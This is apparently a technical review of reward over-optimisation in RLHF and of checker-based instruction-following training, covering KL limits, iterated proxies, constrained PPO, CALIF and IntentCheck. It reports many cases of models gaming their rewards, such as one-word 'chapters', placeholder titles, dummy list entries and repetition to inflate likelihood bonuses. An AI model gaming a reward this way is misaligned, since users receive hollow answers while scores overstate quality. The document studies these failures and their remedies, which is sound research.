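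Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent this fall. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that, at a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the best attainable gold score. The penalty made the model settle sooner, much as stopping training early would. The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a penalty helps only when its strength stops the model near the peak.

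A developer cannot carry a safe KL limit over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both in reaching its peak performance and in declining from it.

### How much optimisation the data supports

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores but could not describe cleanly how α and β depend on it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were barely better than chance. The 2026 re-analysis by Aouad and colleagues supplies a rule for the data. The best attainable gain grows roughly as

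√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence.

The rule takes the smaller of two limits on the gain. Suppose the quality of possible replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n replies then lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A budget of K nats lets a model do about as well as picking the best of e^K replies, so the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and give no information about the rest, so the gain also cannot exceed roughly that of picking the best of those 2M, σ√(2 log 2M).

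The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which justifies about twice the KL budget but raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent. A developer who keeps the same limit after collecting much more data may be giving up some improvement, and one who copies a limit from a project with more data risks over-optimisation.

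Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the smallest proxy's results hardly distinguish it from √(log M). For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M.

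These tests only selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model. They didn't train a model on the proxy, and the preferences came from the gold model, not from people. KL divergence grows much faster in reinforcement learning, so log M nats may not be the right limit there. The rule's curve also levels off instead of falling, so it shows when more optimisation stops helping, but the earlier formula is still needed to describe the damage afterwards.

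### Collecting new comparisons during training

Developers can also retrain the proxy on the model's latest replies. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that, if α and β stay the same and the distances from successive rounds add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds would add βd log k to the gain. In the example, covering the distance of 2.72 in two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30.

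In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested up to four rounds of RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter model against proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvements shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained under every variant they tried.

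Combining the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each round from the original model worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. So fresh comparisons improve the proxy but may not repair a model that has already learned to exploit the old one.

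### Two rewards at once

The experiments described so far used a single score for overall quality. Training with auxiliary constraints involves several scores, each of which may stop helping at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line in conversations from the DailyDialog dataset.

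The first reward, METEOR, measures how closely the model's line resembles the one in the real conversation, based on matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The second comes from a classifier that sorts lines by intent, such as informing or asking a question. This reward is 1 if the model's line has the same intent as the real one and 0 otherwise.

The researchers averaged three other measures of overlap with the real line and three measures of diversity, such as vocabulary size, to get a held-out measure. They chose this combination because it would rise and then fall as training increased either reward, and they say they did not mean it to model human preferences. The peak is therefore partly built into the experiment. The experiment can test whether a training method finds such a peak and stays near it.

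Moskovitz and colleagues first trained the model on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They tracked the held-out score during training and called the reward value at which that score peaked the *proxy point*.

The best values for the two rewards together differed from the best values found for each separately. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose quality is 3x + 3y − x² − y² − xy, where x and y are the two rewards and the last term is harm that arises when both are high. If y stays at zero, the best x is 1.5, and by symmetry the best y is also 1.5 when x stays at zero. Setting both to 1.5 gives a quality of 2.25, the same as setting only one to 1.5 and leaving the other at zero. The best pair is x = 1 and y = 1, which gives a quality of 3.

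The two rewards were correlated, so training on one also changed the other. To find the joint optimum, the researchers fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the held-out scores from all ten runs, with one reward along each axis. They ignored regions with little data. The highest point of the surface gave the joint proxy point, which was a prediction because no single run had reached it. Later training towards this pair gave better held-out scores than training towards the two separate points.

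### Training up to the proxy point

Moskovitz and colleagues used the proxy points as thresholds and enforced them with Lagrange multipliers. They compared three such methods with ordinary PPO and with PPO-SAT, which penalises the squared distance from each threshold but keeps the weights fixed.

| Method | Main aim | Treatment of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards | No thresholds |
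| PPO-SAT | Hit both thresholds | Fixed weights on the misses |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Each reward at or above its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Each reward exactly at its threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at or below its threshold |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO make staying close to the starting model the main task and treat the rewards as constraints. The thresholds keep the model from simply staying where it started. The two methods differ once a reward passes its threshold. μ-PPO stops pushing that reward up, but the reward can still rise as a side effect of training on the other one. In ξ-PPO the multiplier can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down.

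μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best held-out scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead. Under μ-PPO the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. The comparison with PPO was reasonably fair, because the researchers gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to find good weights, as many as they had used to find the proxy points.

All-PPO did worse. It maximises the rewards while its constraints hold them down, and its multipliers swung widely during training. When training ran three times as long as usual, ξ-PPO did better than PPO, although one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the usual time. In that run, the METEOR reward fell below the threshold and the held-out score also dropped.

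The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. The main runs used 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. When the researchers lowered both by 10 per cent, the model improved faster at first, because it reached the thresholds early and training then shifted towards keeping it close to its starting point, but its held-out score levelled off lower. When they raised both by 10 per cent, training put too little weight on keeping the model close to its starting point and kept increasing the rewards past the point where they were useful, which also lowered the held-out score.

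### Finding the thresholds in a single run

Ten preliminary runs would take a lot of computation for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during training. They used the *Nelder–Mead* method, which moves towards a maximum without calculating slopes. With two rewards, it keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. The researchers train the model towards each pair with ξ-PPO and score the result on the held-out measure. The method then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two.

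Suppose the two better pairs are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.48, 0.22), with intent first, and the worst is (0.44, 0.22). The midpoint of the better pairs is (0.47, 0.21), and reflecting the worst pair through it gives the next candidate, (0.50, 0.20). If that is the best so far, the method tries a point further in the same direction. If it is poor, the method tries one closer in, and if that is also poor, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

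The search had to start near the untrained model's own scores, since random starting points often gave combinations of scores the model couldn't reach. The researchers limited each candidate to an eighth of the total training steps. The search performed well in one run of 256,000 steps, whereas tuning PPO took ten runs of 128,000. Some runs found the best point on the fitted surface, but others settled on a lower peak nearby. The range of attainable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

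In a further test with three rewards, the search again outperformed PPO, with a third of the training steps. But the third reward was BLEU, one of the six measures in the original held-out score. Unless the researchers removed BLEU from that score for this test, the score was no longer fully held out.

All these methods, including the search, need some access to the measure developers care about. In this experiment a program could compute it at any time, but in practice a developer would have to pause training and ask people, or trust another model. The sample replies suggest that the choice of measure matters a lot. In one conversation, a speaker says a university has rejected them. PPO-SAT's model asked "What do you mean? Did something happen to you?" and scored 0.62. ξ-PPO's model asked "What did you do?" and scored 0.65, although most people would probably find the first reply kinder.

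### The same method with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* when they applied ξ-PPO to Alpaca-7B, a model many times larger than GPT-2. They used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and learned proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion. Each setting had only one reward. They found its proxy point by running PPO several times without a KL penalty and choosing the most cautious value.

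ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward went on changing. Training was also unstable, and the length of the replies varied unpredictably. A proxy point is a value on the path that one kind of training took. Very different replies can earn the same proxy score, so a model that reaches that score by another path may be better or worse.

The instability is a useful warning, but it might partly reflect the experimental setup. The researchers used ξ-PPO as a baseline for comparison with their own method, and they changed how it limited the multiplier because their runs had fewer training steps.

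Dai and colleagues based their own method on a more direct test of when the proxy is reliable. They estimated each token's probability under the proxy's training data and treated tokens with almost no probability as unsupported. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the replies contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1 per cent when they contained unsupported ones. The share of replies with unsupported tokens grew during training. Penalising these tokens kept the gold reward rising at KL divergences where runs with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to over-optimise. These results fit Gao and colleagues' explanation of why the gold score falls.

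### More accurate judges can train worse models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that DPO and related methods also get worse at high KL divergence. In the online version of DPO, a judge picks the better of two newly generated replies at each step, so a faulty judge can mislead the model much as a faulty reward model can.

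Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested online DPO on creative writing. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. The researchers used this judge to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some proxies gave a verdict immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

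At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained models that reached a higher peak rating. In one run with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the model's gold rating rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer a story from the model at its peak to one from the model at the end about 85 per cent of the time. A model trained with the same kind of judge, but one that had not yet had any specialised training, finished higher, at 542. An earlier, less accurate version of a reasoning judge sometimes trained a better writer than the final version did.

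Accuracy on a fixed test therefore does not show how far a developer can safely optimise against a judge, because the test contains stories by people and training soon produces a different kind of story. Larger judges still helped, as they had for Gao and colleagues. Among the judges that answered immediately, increasing the judge's size produced better writers even when it was already bigger than the model being trained.

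The advantage of immediate answers is less certain. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge also answered immediately, and could share biases with the proxies that looked best. A limited follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different judge was inconclusive.

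## Constraints checked by a program

A program can count words without the errors a judge model can make when assessing a story. Developers therefore use such programs to test how well models follow instructions and, more recently, to reward models in training. But the program doesn't check whether the reply answers the request, and several research groups have found that models trained only on the program's score meet more constraints but give worse answers.

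### From test to training reward

The best-known test is IFEval, from 2023. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one to three constraints, such as a minimum length or a keyword that must appear three times, and a short Python function checks each constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues built a harder test, IFBench, mostly by adding their 58 new constraints to requests that people had sent to chatbots. One constraint might require every fourth word to be in French. Another requires two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose lengths are prime numbers.

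The same researchers wrote 29 further constraints for training, called IFTrain. To make a training prompt, they took a request from an existing collection and added one or more constraints from IFTrain and IFEval, leaving out combinations that contradict each other. They then trained models with GRPO, using the reward

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if the reply meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is that constraint's weight. If every weight is 1, a reply that meets four of its five constraints earns 4. Other developers average the checks, or reward only replies that pass all of them. None of these formulas has a term for how well the reply answers the underlying request.

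Using the checkers for reinforcement learning produces much higher scores than using them to choose fixed training examples. Pyatkin and colleagues also used the checkers to pick preferred and rejected replies for DPO. With the same starting model and prompts, DPO scored 79.7 on IFEval and GRPO scored 89.7.

### Better compliance, worse answers

Their main experiment started from a DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

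| Test | Before | After training on checks |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares each reply with one from a reference system, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. The model lost more than a third of its wins, though Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm slight. AlpacaEval's requests don't include the constraints added in training, so the loss came from a change in how the model answered ordinary requests, not from obeying those constraints. The GSM8K score barely moved, perhaps because the benchmark checks only the final number, which a terse reply can still get right.

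Pyatkin and colleagues print one reply that shows how bad the answers can get. The user asked what discount would give the highest daily profit for a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more pots a day for every yuan it takes off the price. The user also asked for at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The model kept writing the five required words in bold. The correct answer is a discount of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan, and 972 words are more than enough to explain it.

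That reply was long because the user set a minimum length. Many other constraints favour short replies, because each extra sentence is another chance to break a rule. If each sentence has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the rule, a ten-sentence answer passes about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a one-sentence answer. Training on the check will then shorten answers even if nobody asked for brevity.

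In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured this shortening when they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on IFTrain. The median length of its replies to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38 per cent of all replies had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and received the full score.

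*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar shortcuts with the group's own training prompts. A model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", can pass the check by returning "<<title>>" itself. Models also produced lists with dummy entries, or repeated a single letter to reach a required count. To measure how often a model used such tricks, the researchers wrote prompts that invite them and kept those prompts out of training. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using program checks alone, the rate peaked at about 66 per cent.

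In the broadest comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written-out reasoning, and also Tülu 3 8B. On average over these five settings, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 per cent, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. Quality fell in every setting. Compliance rose most and quality fell most on prompts that constrained individual words, which had been hardest for the models before training. Replies to those prompts also became much shorter.

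### Released models

Developers of released models rarely train on constraint checks alone. Yoon and colleagues compared three models from the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 family before and after reinforcement learning. In all three, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose and response quality fell. The comparison cannot show that the constraint reward caused the decline, because the training also covered maths, code and general chat, with a judge model scoring the chat replies. Only 29 per cent of the prompts for the family's reasoning models carried checkable constraints.

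*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, allows a partial check with a different measure of quality. The "Think" models write out their reasoning, and the "Instruct" models answer directly.

| Model | IFBench, before → after | AlpacaEval 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Think 32B | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| Think 32B, longer training | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
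| Instruct 7B | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

Run-to-run variation in AlpacaEval scores, typically about 1.2 points, could explain the small changes in the 7B models but not the much larger declines in the 32B models. When the developers extended the training of Think 32B from 750 to 2,300 steps, IFBench rose by another 20.5 points and AlpacaEval fell by another 5.1, while maths scores kept improving. The pattern is therefore common in this family, though not universal.

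A more controlled experiment in *Olmo 3* comes closer to isolating the cause. When the developers trained a 7B model only on IFEval constraints, its AlpacaEval scores fell as its IFEval scores rose. When they trained the same model on the full mixture, it did about as well on IFEval and kept a high AlpacaEval score. They attribute the high AlpacaEval score to the judge's reward for chat, which the model could not earn with an empty reply. Mixing tasks is therefore a remedy by itself, although the 32B run suggests that it may not be enough in longer training.

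Yoon and colleagues also tested leading commercial and open models. All of them answered well when given a request alone. When the researchers added a constraint, the models that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality, as in DeepSeek V4 Pro's five-numbers reply. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, so it would count that reply as a success.

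However, this correlation could also arise without over-training. Meeting a difficult constraint may require a worse answer than a model would give if it ignored the constraint, so the models that meet constraints most often would lose the most quality. Comparing different companies' models cannot separate the two explanations, because their training also differs in many other ways.

### The term that the reward leaves out

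Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what is missing from the reward. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a reply. Then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The left-hand side is the probability of the reply given both the request and the constraints, under some ideal distribution of replies. On the right, p(c | y, x) is the probability that the reply meets the constraints, and p(y | x) is how probable the reply would be if the user had made the request without them. The denominator is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect which reply is best. Taking logarithms, the best reply is the one that maximises

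log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The reward includes the checker's score as a proxy for the first term but has no proxy for the second. The three-sentence explanation of the Python function and the reply "config" do equally well on the first term, but "config" should do far worse on the second because it is an unlikely response to a request for an explanation.

The reference model can provide an estimate of the second term. Yoon and colleagues gave it the request without the constraints and measured the average log-probability it assigned to the reply's tokens. For the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning, training on the checks lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The three OLMo 3 models also gave less likely replies after reinforcement learning.

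Averaging log-probability per token departs from Bayes' rule, which uses the total for the whole reply. The total falls with every extra token, so short replies tend to score higher. In one example, a user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. Before training, the model wrote a passable explanation that averaged −1.25 per token. After training on the checks, it wrote one sentence on the subject, followed by "Every sentence ends with an emoji", and averaged −5.05. If those replies were 150 and 25 tokens long, their totals would be about −188 and −126, and the worse reply would score higher under Bayes' rule. The average avoids this problem, but the derivation doesn't justify using it. A high average also shows only that a reply is predictable, not that it is good.

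A heavier KL penalty did not solve the problem for Yoon and colleagues, who tried seven strengths on the same Qwen3 model. The heaviest brought quality back to its starting value of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction then rose only from 22.22 to 23.00 per cent. Guo and colleagues found that their model kept using shortcuts at a high rate under a KL penalty.

### Adding a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues proposed combining the checks with a reward model that scores general quality. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

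- V + 1 if V is above zero and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above zero and S is 7 or less
- V if V is zero or less.

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. A reply can earn the quality bonus only if it meets at least one constraint.

With this reward, Tülu 3 8B reached 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It kept most of its general quality but only about a quarter of the IFBench gain that the checks alone had produced. The gate may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also sampled 8 replies per prompt instead of the usual 16 and reported the result after 1,100 steps, while a typical run lasted about 2,000.

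The formula can still score a hollow reply above a good one. With one constraint worth one point, a hollow reply that meets it scores 0.5, while a good answer that misses it scores 0. With five such constraints, a hollow reply meeting all five scores 4.5, while a good answer meeting three scores 4. Because the quality bonus is fixed, it matters relatively less as constraints are added.

Guo and colleagues addressed this gap with a stricter gate called IntentCheck. A judge model infers what the user wanted and decides whether the reply provides it. The reply earns 1 if it passes this test and every constraint check, and 0 otherwise. IntentCheck reduced the rate of shortcuts on their trap prompts from 14.53 to 7.60 per cent. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 72.6 to 83.7 on IFEval, and its average over 12 tests of general ability hardly changed. Without IntentCheck, the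 model reached 90.0 on IFEval but had a high rate of shortcuts, so part of that score probably came from replies that users would not want.

Under a strict gate, a good reply that the judge wrongly rejects gets no reward, and a hollow reply that the judge accepts gets full reward. Guo and colleagues chose training prompts that a model could satisfy sometimes but not always, to reduce the chance that every sampled reply would fail.

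### Rewarding likely answers, within limits

Yoon and colleagues wanted to supply the missing term without running a judge during training. They first added a bonus that rises with the reply's likelihood. Let r be the average of the constraint checks and ℓ the average log-probability per token, measured by the reference model on the request alone. A reply that met at least one constraint earned

r + 0.1 × exp(ℓ).

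This reward made the answers worse than training on the checks alone did. The Qwen3 model's replies grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, because once a phrase has appeared several times, the reference model predicts the next repetition with near certainty, and each repeated token raises the average log-probability. For example, 100 ordinary tokens averaging −1.5, followed by 400 repeated ones averaging −0.1, give an overall average of −0.38, which makes the bonus about three times as large as for the ordinary tokens alone.

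Their final method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), pays a fixed bonus for likelihoods within a range. Before training, the reference model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The researchers measure the likelihood of both replies given only the request. The constrained reply normally has the lower likelihood, ℓ₀, and sets the floor. The unconstrained reply sets the ceiling, ℓ₁. During training, a new reply earns

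- r if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and r is above zero
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

Suppose the floor is −1.5, the ceiling is −0.8, and three replies meet every constraint. A fragment averaging −5 scores 1, a normal answer averaging −1.2 scores 1.1, and a repetitive answer averaging −0.4 scores 0. The ceiling is a cautious choice, based on the assumption that a reply more predictable than the reference model's natural answer is unlikely to be better.

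Yoon and colleagues removed the floor and the ceiling in turn to test whether both were necessary. They ran this test on the smallest Qwen3 model, without reasoning.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
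| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The model went back to very short replies when the floor was removed, and removing the ceiling made replies longer, more predictable and lower in quality. A model could in principle still land inside the range by combining a few improbable tokens with enough repetition. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the CALIF model's replies were about as varied as before training.

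A bonus of 0.1 can matter next to a reward of 1 for compliance, probably because standard GRPO magnifies the bonus when all the sampled replies comply, just as it magnifies a small formatting bonus when all the answers are correct. This would also explain why CALIF still preserved quality when the researchers reduced the bonus to 0.001.

Over the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 per cent, about 43 per cent of the gain from the checks alone. Quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it started. CALIF needs little extra computation, but it depends on the starting model already answering requests well. If that model gives poor answers, CALIF still gives the bonus to replies that resemble them.

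A judge model can supply the bonus instead. For Tülu 3 8B, a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge led to somewhat higher answer quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 against 29.78 per cent). Yoon and colleagues gave the judge the same instructions they later used to measure quality, which gave it an advantage on that measure. CALIF did better on most of the other benchmarks for Tülu 3 8B, but the results were mixed for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning.

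### Putting the content in the reward

Goldstein and colleagues changed the training tasks so that the constraints cover the content. Each task in their dataset, LIFT-Train, is to write a document on a given topic, usually with a set outline. One example from the matching test, LIFT-Bench, is a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships. Its history section must explain how the championships began and why they matter, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A program counts the uses of "tournament" and checks the language. A judge model receives only the section's text and decides whether it covers the required content.

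The reward for a document with an outline is

0.1 × (share of outline constraints met) + 0.9 × (share of all other constraints met).

Goldstein and colleagues write that a document without meaningful content would earn almost nothing. Their formula doesn't guarantee this, because the 90 per cent also includes program-checked constraints such as keyword counts. If half of the constraints in that 90 per cent concern content, a document that fails those but meets all the rest earns 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. A full answer still earns nearly twice as much, whereas under IFTrain both would earn the same.

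In training, replies to LIFT-Train's prompts had a median length between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of the high-scoring replies had fewer than 30 words. The comparison with IFTrain is weak because LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, while IFTrain's prompts often call for much less. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines, in which the constraints apply to the whole reply, as in IFTrain. Those replies did not collapse in length either, which supports their explanation, but the topics still differed from IFTrain's. Training on identical prompts, with and without the content requirements, would be a cleaner test.

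The judge is also lenient. Human annotators labelled 305 judged constraints, each with the text it applied to, and rejected 78, of which the judge had accepted 45. The judge did much worse when it received the whole document and the full list of constraints, accepting 292 of the 305, so limiting it to the relevant text helped. But a model trained for longer could learn to write inadequate sections that this judge accepts.

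### What the repairs give up

The table compares the three repairs. In the AdvancedIF test, a judge grades replies against lists of criteria written by experts.

| Repair and model | IFBench: before / checks alone / repaired | Quality measure: before / checks alone / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model gate, Tülu 3 8B | 25.5 / 44.6 / 30 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 / 21.3 / 31.6 |
| CALIF, average of five settings | 26.98 / 44.93 / 34.64 | Judge's rating: 4.51 / 2.96 / 4.59 |
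| LIFT-Train, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 / 43.0 / 27.8 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 / 37.4 / 40.1 |

CALIF appears to give up the least compliance, but the methods weren't all tested on the same models. On Tülu 3 8B, CALIF and the reward-model gate scored almost the same on IFBench (29.78 and 30). LIFT-Train kept almost none of the gain. That may be weak evidence about its reward, because its training tasks don't include IFBench's unusual constraints, which a model has to train on to meet.

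LIFT-Train's benefits outside its own test are also small. Training on it raised the model's AdvancedIF score by 0.9 points, while training on IFTrain lowered it by 1.8. On ComplexBench, another test with content criteria, the changes were +0.3 with LIFT-Train and −0.8 with IFTrain. Goldstein and colleagues report these figures for a single model without margins of error, so they are better evidence that LIFT-Train did no harm than that it helped. The model's score on LIFT-Bench nearly doubled, from 42.3 to 82.2, but that test uses the same kind of task and the same scoring as the training.

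The IFBench columns overstate the loss from the repairs, because they count replies that obey the constraints without answering the request as successes. A fairer measure would count only replies that do both. AdvancedIF comes close, since it reports the share of replies that meet every criterion. Averaged over the five settings that Yoon and colleagues report, this share was 28.3 per cent before training, 27.6 per cent after training on the checks alone and 31.8 per cent with CALIF. The large IFBench gain from training on the checks alone therefore disappears on AdvancedIF, while CALIF, which gained less on IFBench, still shows an improvement.

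Nearly all these measures of quality rely on judge models. Yoon and colleagues used one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of their results after training. They asked it to consider depth and creativity as well as accuracy, so it may mark down short answers that would satisfy a user. No human ratings support the averages. The worst failures are obvious without a judge, such as giving "China" as a chapter of a history book. A different research group found the collapse in length by counting words, which also requires no judge.

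Model size is a more serious limitation. The experiments that isolate the checker reward used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Quality also fell in the larger 32B OLMo models, but their training mixed several rewards. Larger models may be better at satisfying a constraint while still answering well, but they may also be better at finding shortcuts. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

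### How much quality would obedience cost anyway?

A model cannot follow some constraints and also answer the request well. One in IFBench reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." Another requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not to answer it. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid such conflicts, but their published list includes both of these constraints. A judge that compares the reply only with the request will give a very low score to a reply that follows either constraint perfectly.

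Constraints that tell the model to copy text instead of answering are too rare to explain the whole drop in quality. They make up three of IFBench's 58 constraints, so if they appear as often as the others, they affect about 5 per cent of prompts. Even if quality on those prompts fell from 10 to 1, the average would fall by less than half a point, but it actually fell by 1.55 in the five settings. Three of IFTrain's 29 constraints also tell the model to copy something and not answer or follow it. Training therefore sometimes rewards the model for correctly ignoring the request, and this habit might carry over to other prompts.

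Many other constraints make a good answer harder to write without ruling it out. Using only words of prime length would hurt almost any explanation. Other constraints barely affect the quality of the answer. For example, one user wanted definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model gave definitions but ignored the format, and the judge rated its reply 5. After training on the checks, it listed the four names without defining them and got 1. The model trained with CALIF gave four definitions in the required format and got 6.

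More systematic evidence comes from prompts where a model failed the checks before training and passed them afterwards. On these prompts, quality fell by 2.05 points after training on the checks alone and by 0.28 points with CALIF. The difference of about 1.8 points may overstate how much of the loss was avoidable, because CALIF learned to satisfy fewer prompts, possibly those with easier constraints. Satisfying the harder constraints may itself lower quality by considerably more than 0.28 points.

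The evidence is firmer for prompts the model had already passed before training. The average loss of 1.26 points on these prompts was largely avoidable, since the model had already written better answers that complied, and CALIF avoided the loss. For prompts the model passed only after training, researchers could estimate the unavoidable loss by having skilled writers attempt each one and other people rate the results.

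## Output formats and accuracy

Developers usually require a fixed format when another program has to read a model's reply. The most common is JSON, which labels each piece of data, as in {"answer": 77}. Many models get fewer questions right in JSON than in ordinary text, even though a format, unlike a rule that limits word choice, governs only how an answer looks and in principle shouldn't make it worse.

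A user can ask for a format such as JSON in the prompt. The *decoder*, the software that chooses each token from the model's probabilities, can block any token that would break the format. Developers can also reward correct formatting during training. Of these three methods, only the reward changes the model's parameters.

Most research on output formats concerns prompts and decoders. It can show that a format lowers a model's accuracy, and sometimes that the same model could have answered correctly in that format, but not that a format reward caused the drop. A released model may have had the same weakness before anyone trained it on formats.

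### How a decoder enforces a format

In *constrained decoding*, developers give the decoder a grammar, a set of rules that defines which replies are valid. At each step the decoder masks every token that would break the grammar, which means setting its probability to zero, and scales up the rest:

P_masked(t) = P(t) × v(t) / Z.

Here P(t) is the model's probability for token t given the text so far, v(t) is 1 if the grammar allows t and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a model would begin its reply with "Let" 70 per cent of the time and with "{" 20 per cent of the time. If the reply must begin with "{", then Z is 0.2 and the masked probability of "{" is 1.

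The mask checks only the next token, which can distort the result. Suppose the grammar allows a reply to begin with either A or B, and the model gives them equal probability. Without the mask, it would complete a valid reply 99 per cent of the time after A but only 1 per cent of the time after B, so 1 per cent of its valid replies would begin with B. A masked decoder picks B half the time and then forces the model through a continuation that it would otherwise almost never produce. Several research groups have built decoders to correct this distortion, on the assumption that it is the main reason formats hurt accuracy.

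### The format tax

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested that assumption. They define the *format tax* as

format tax = performance in free text − performance in the required format.

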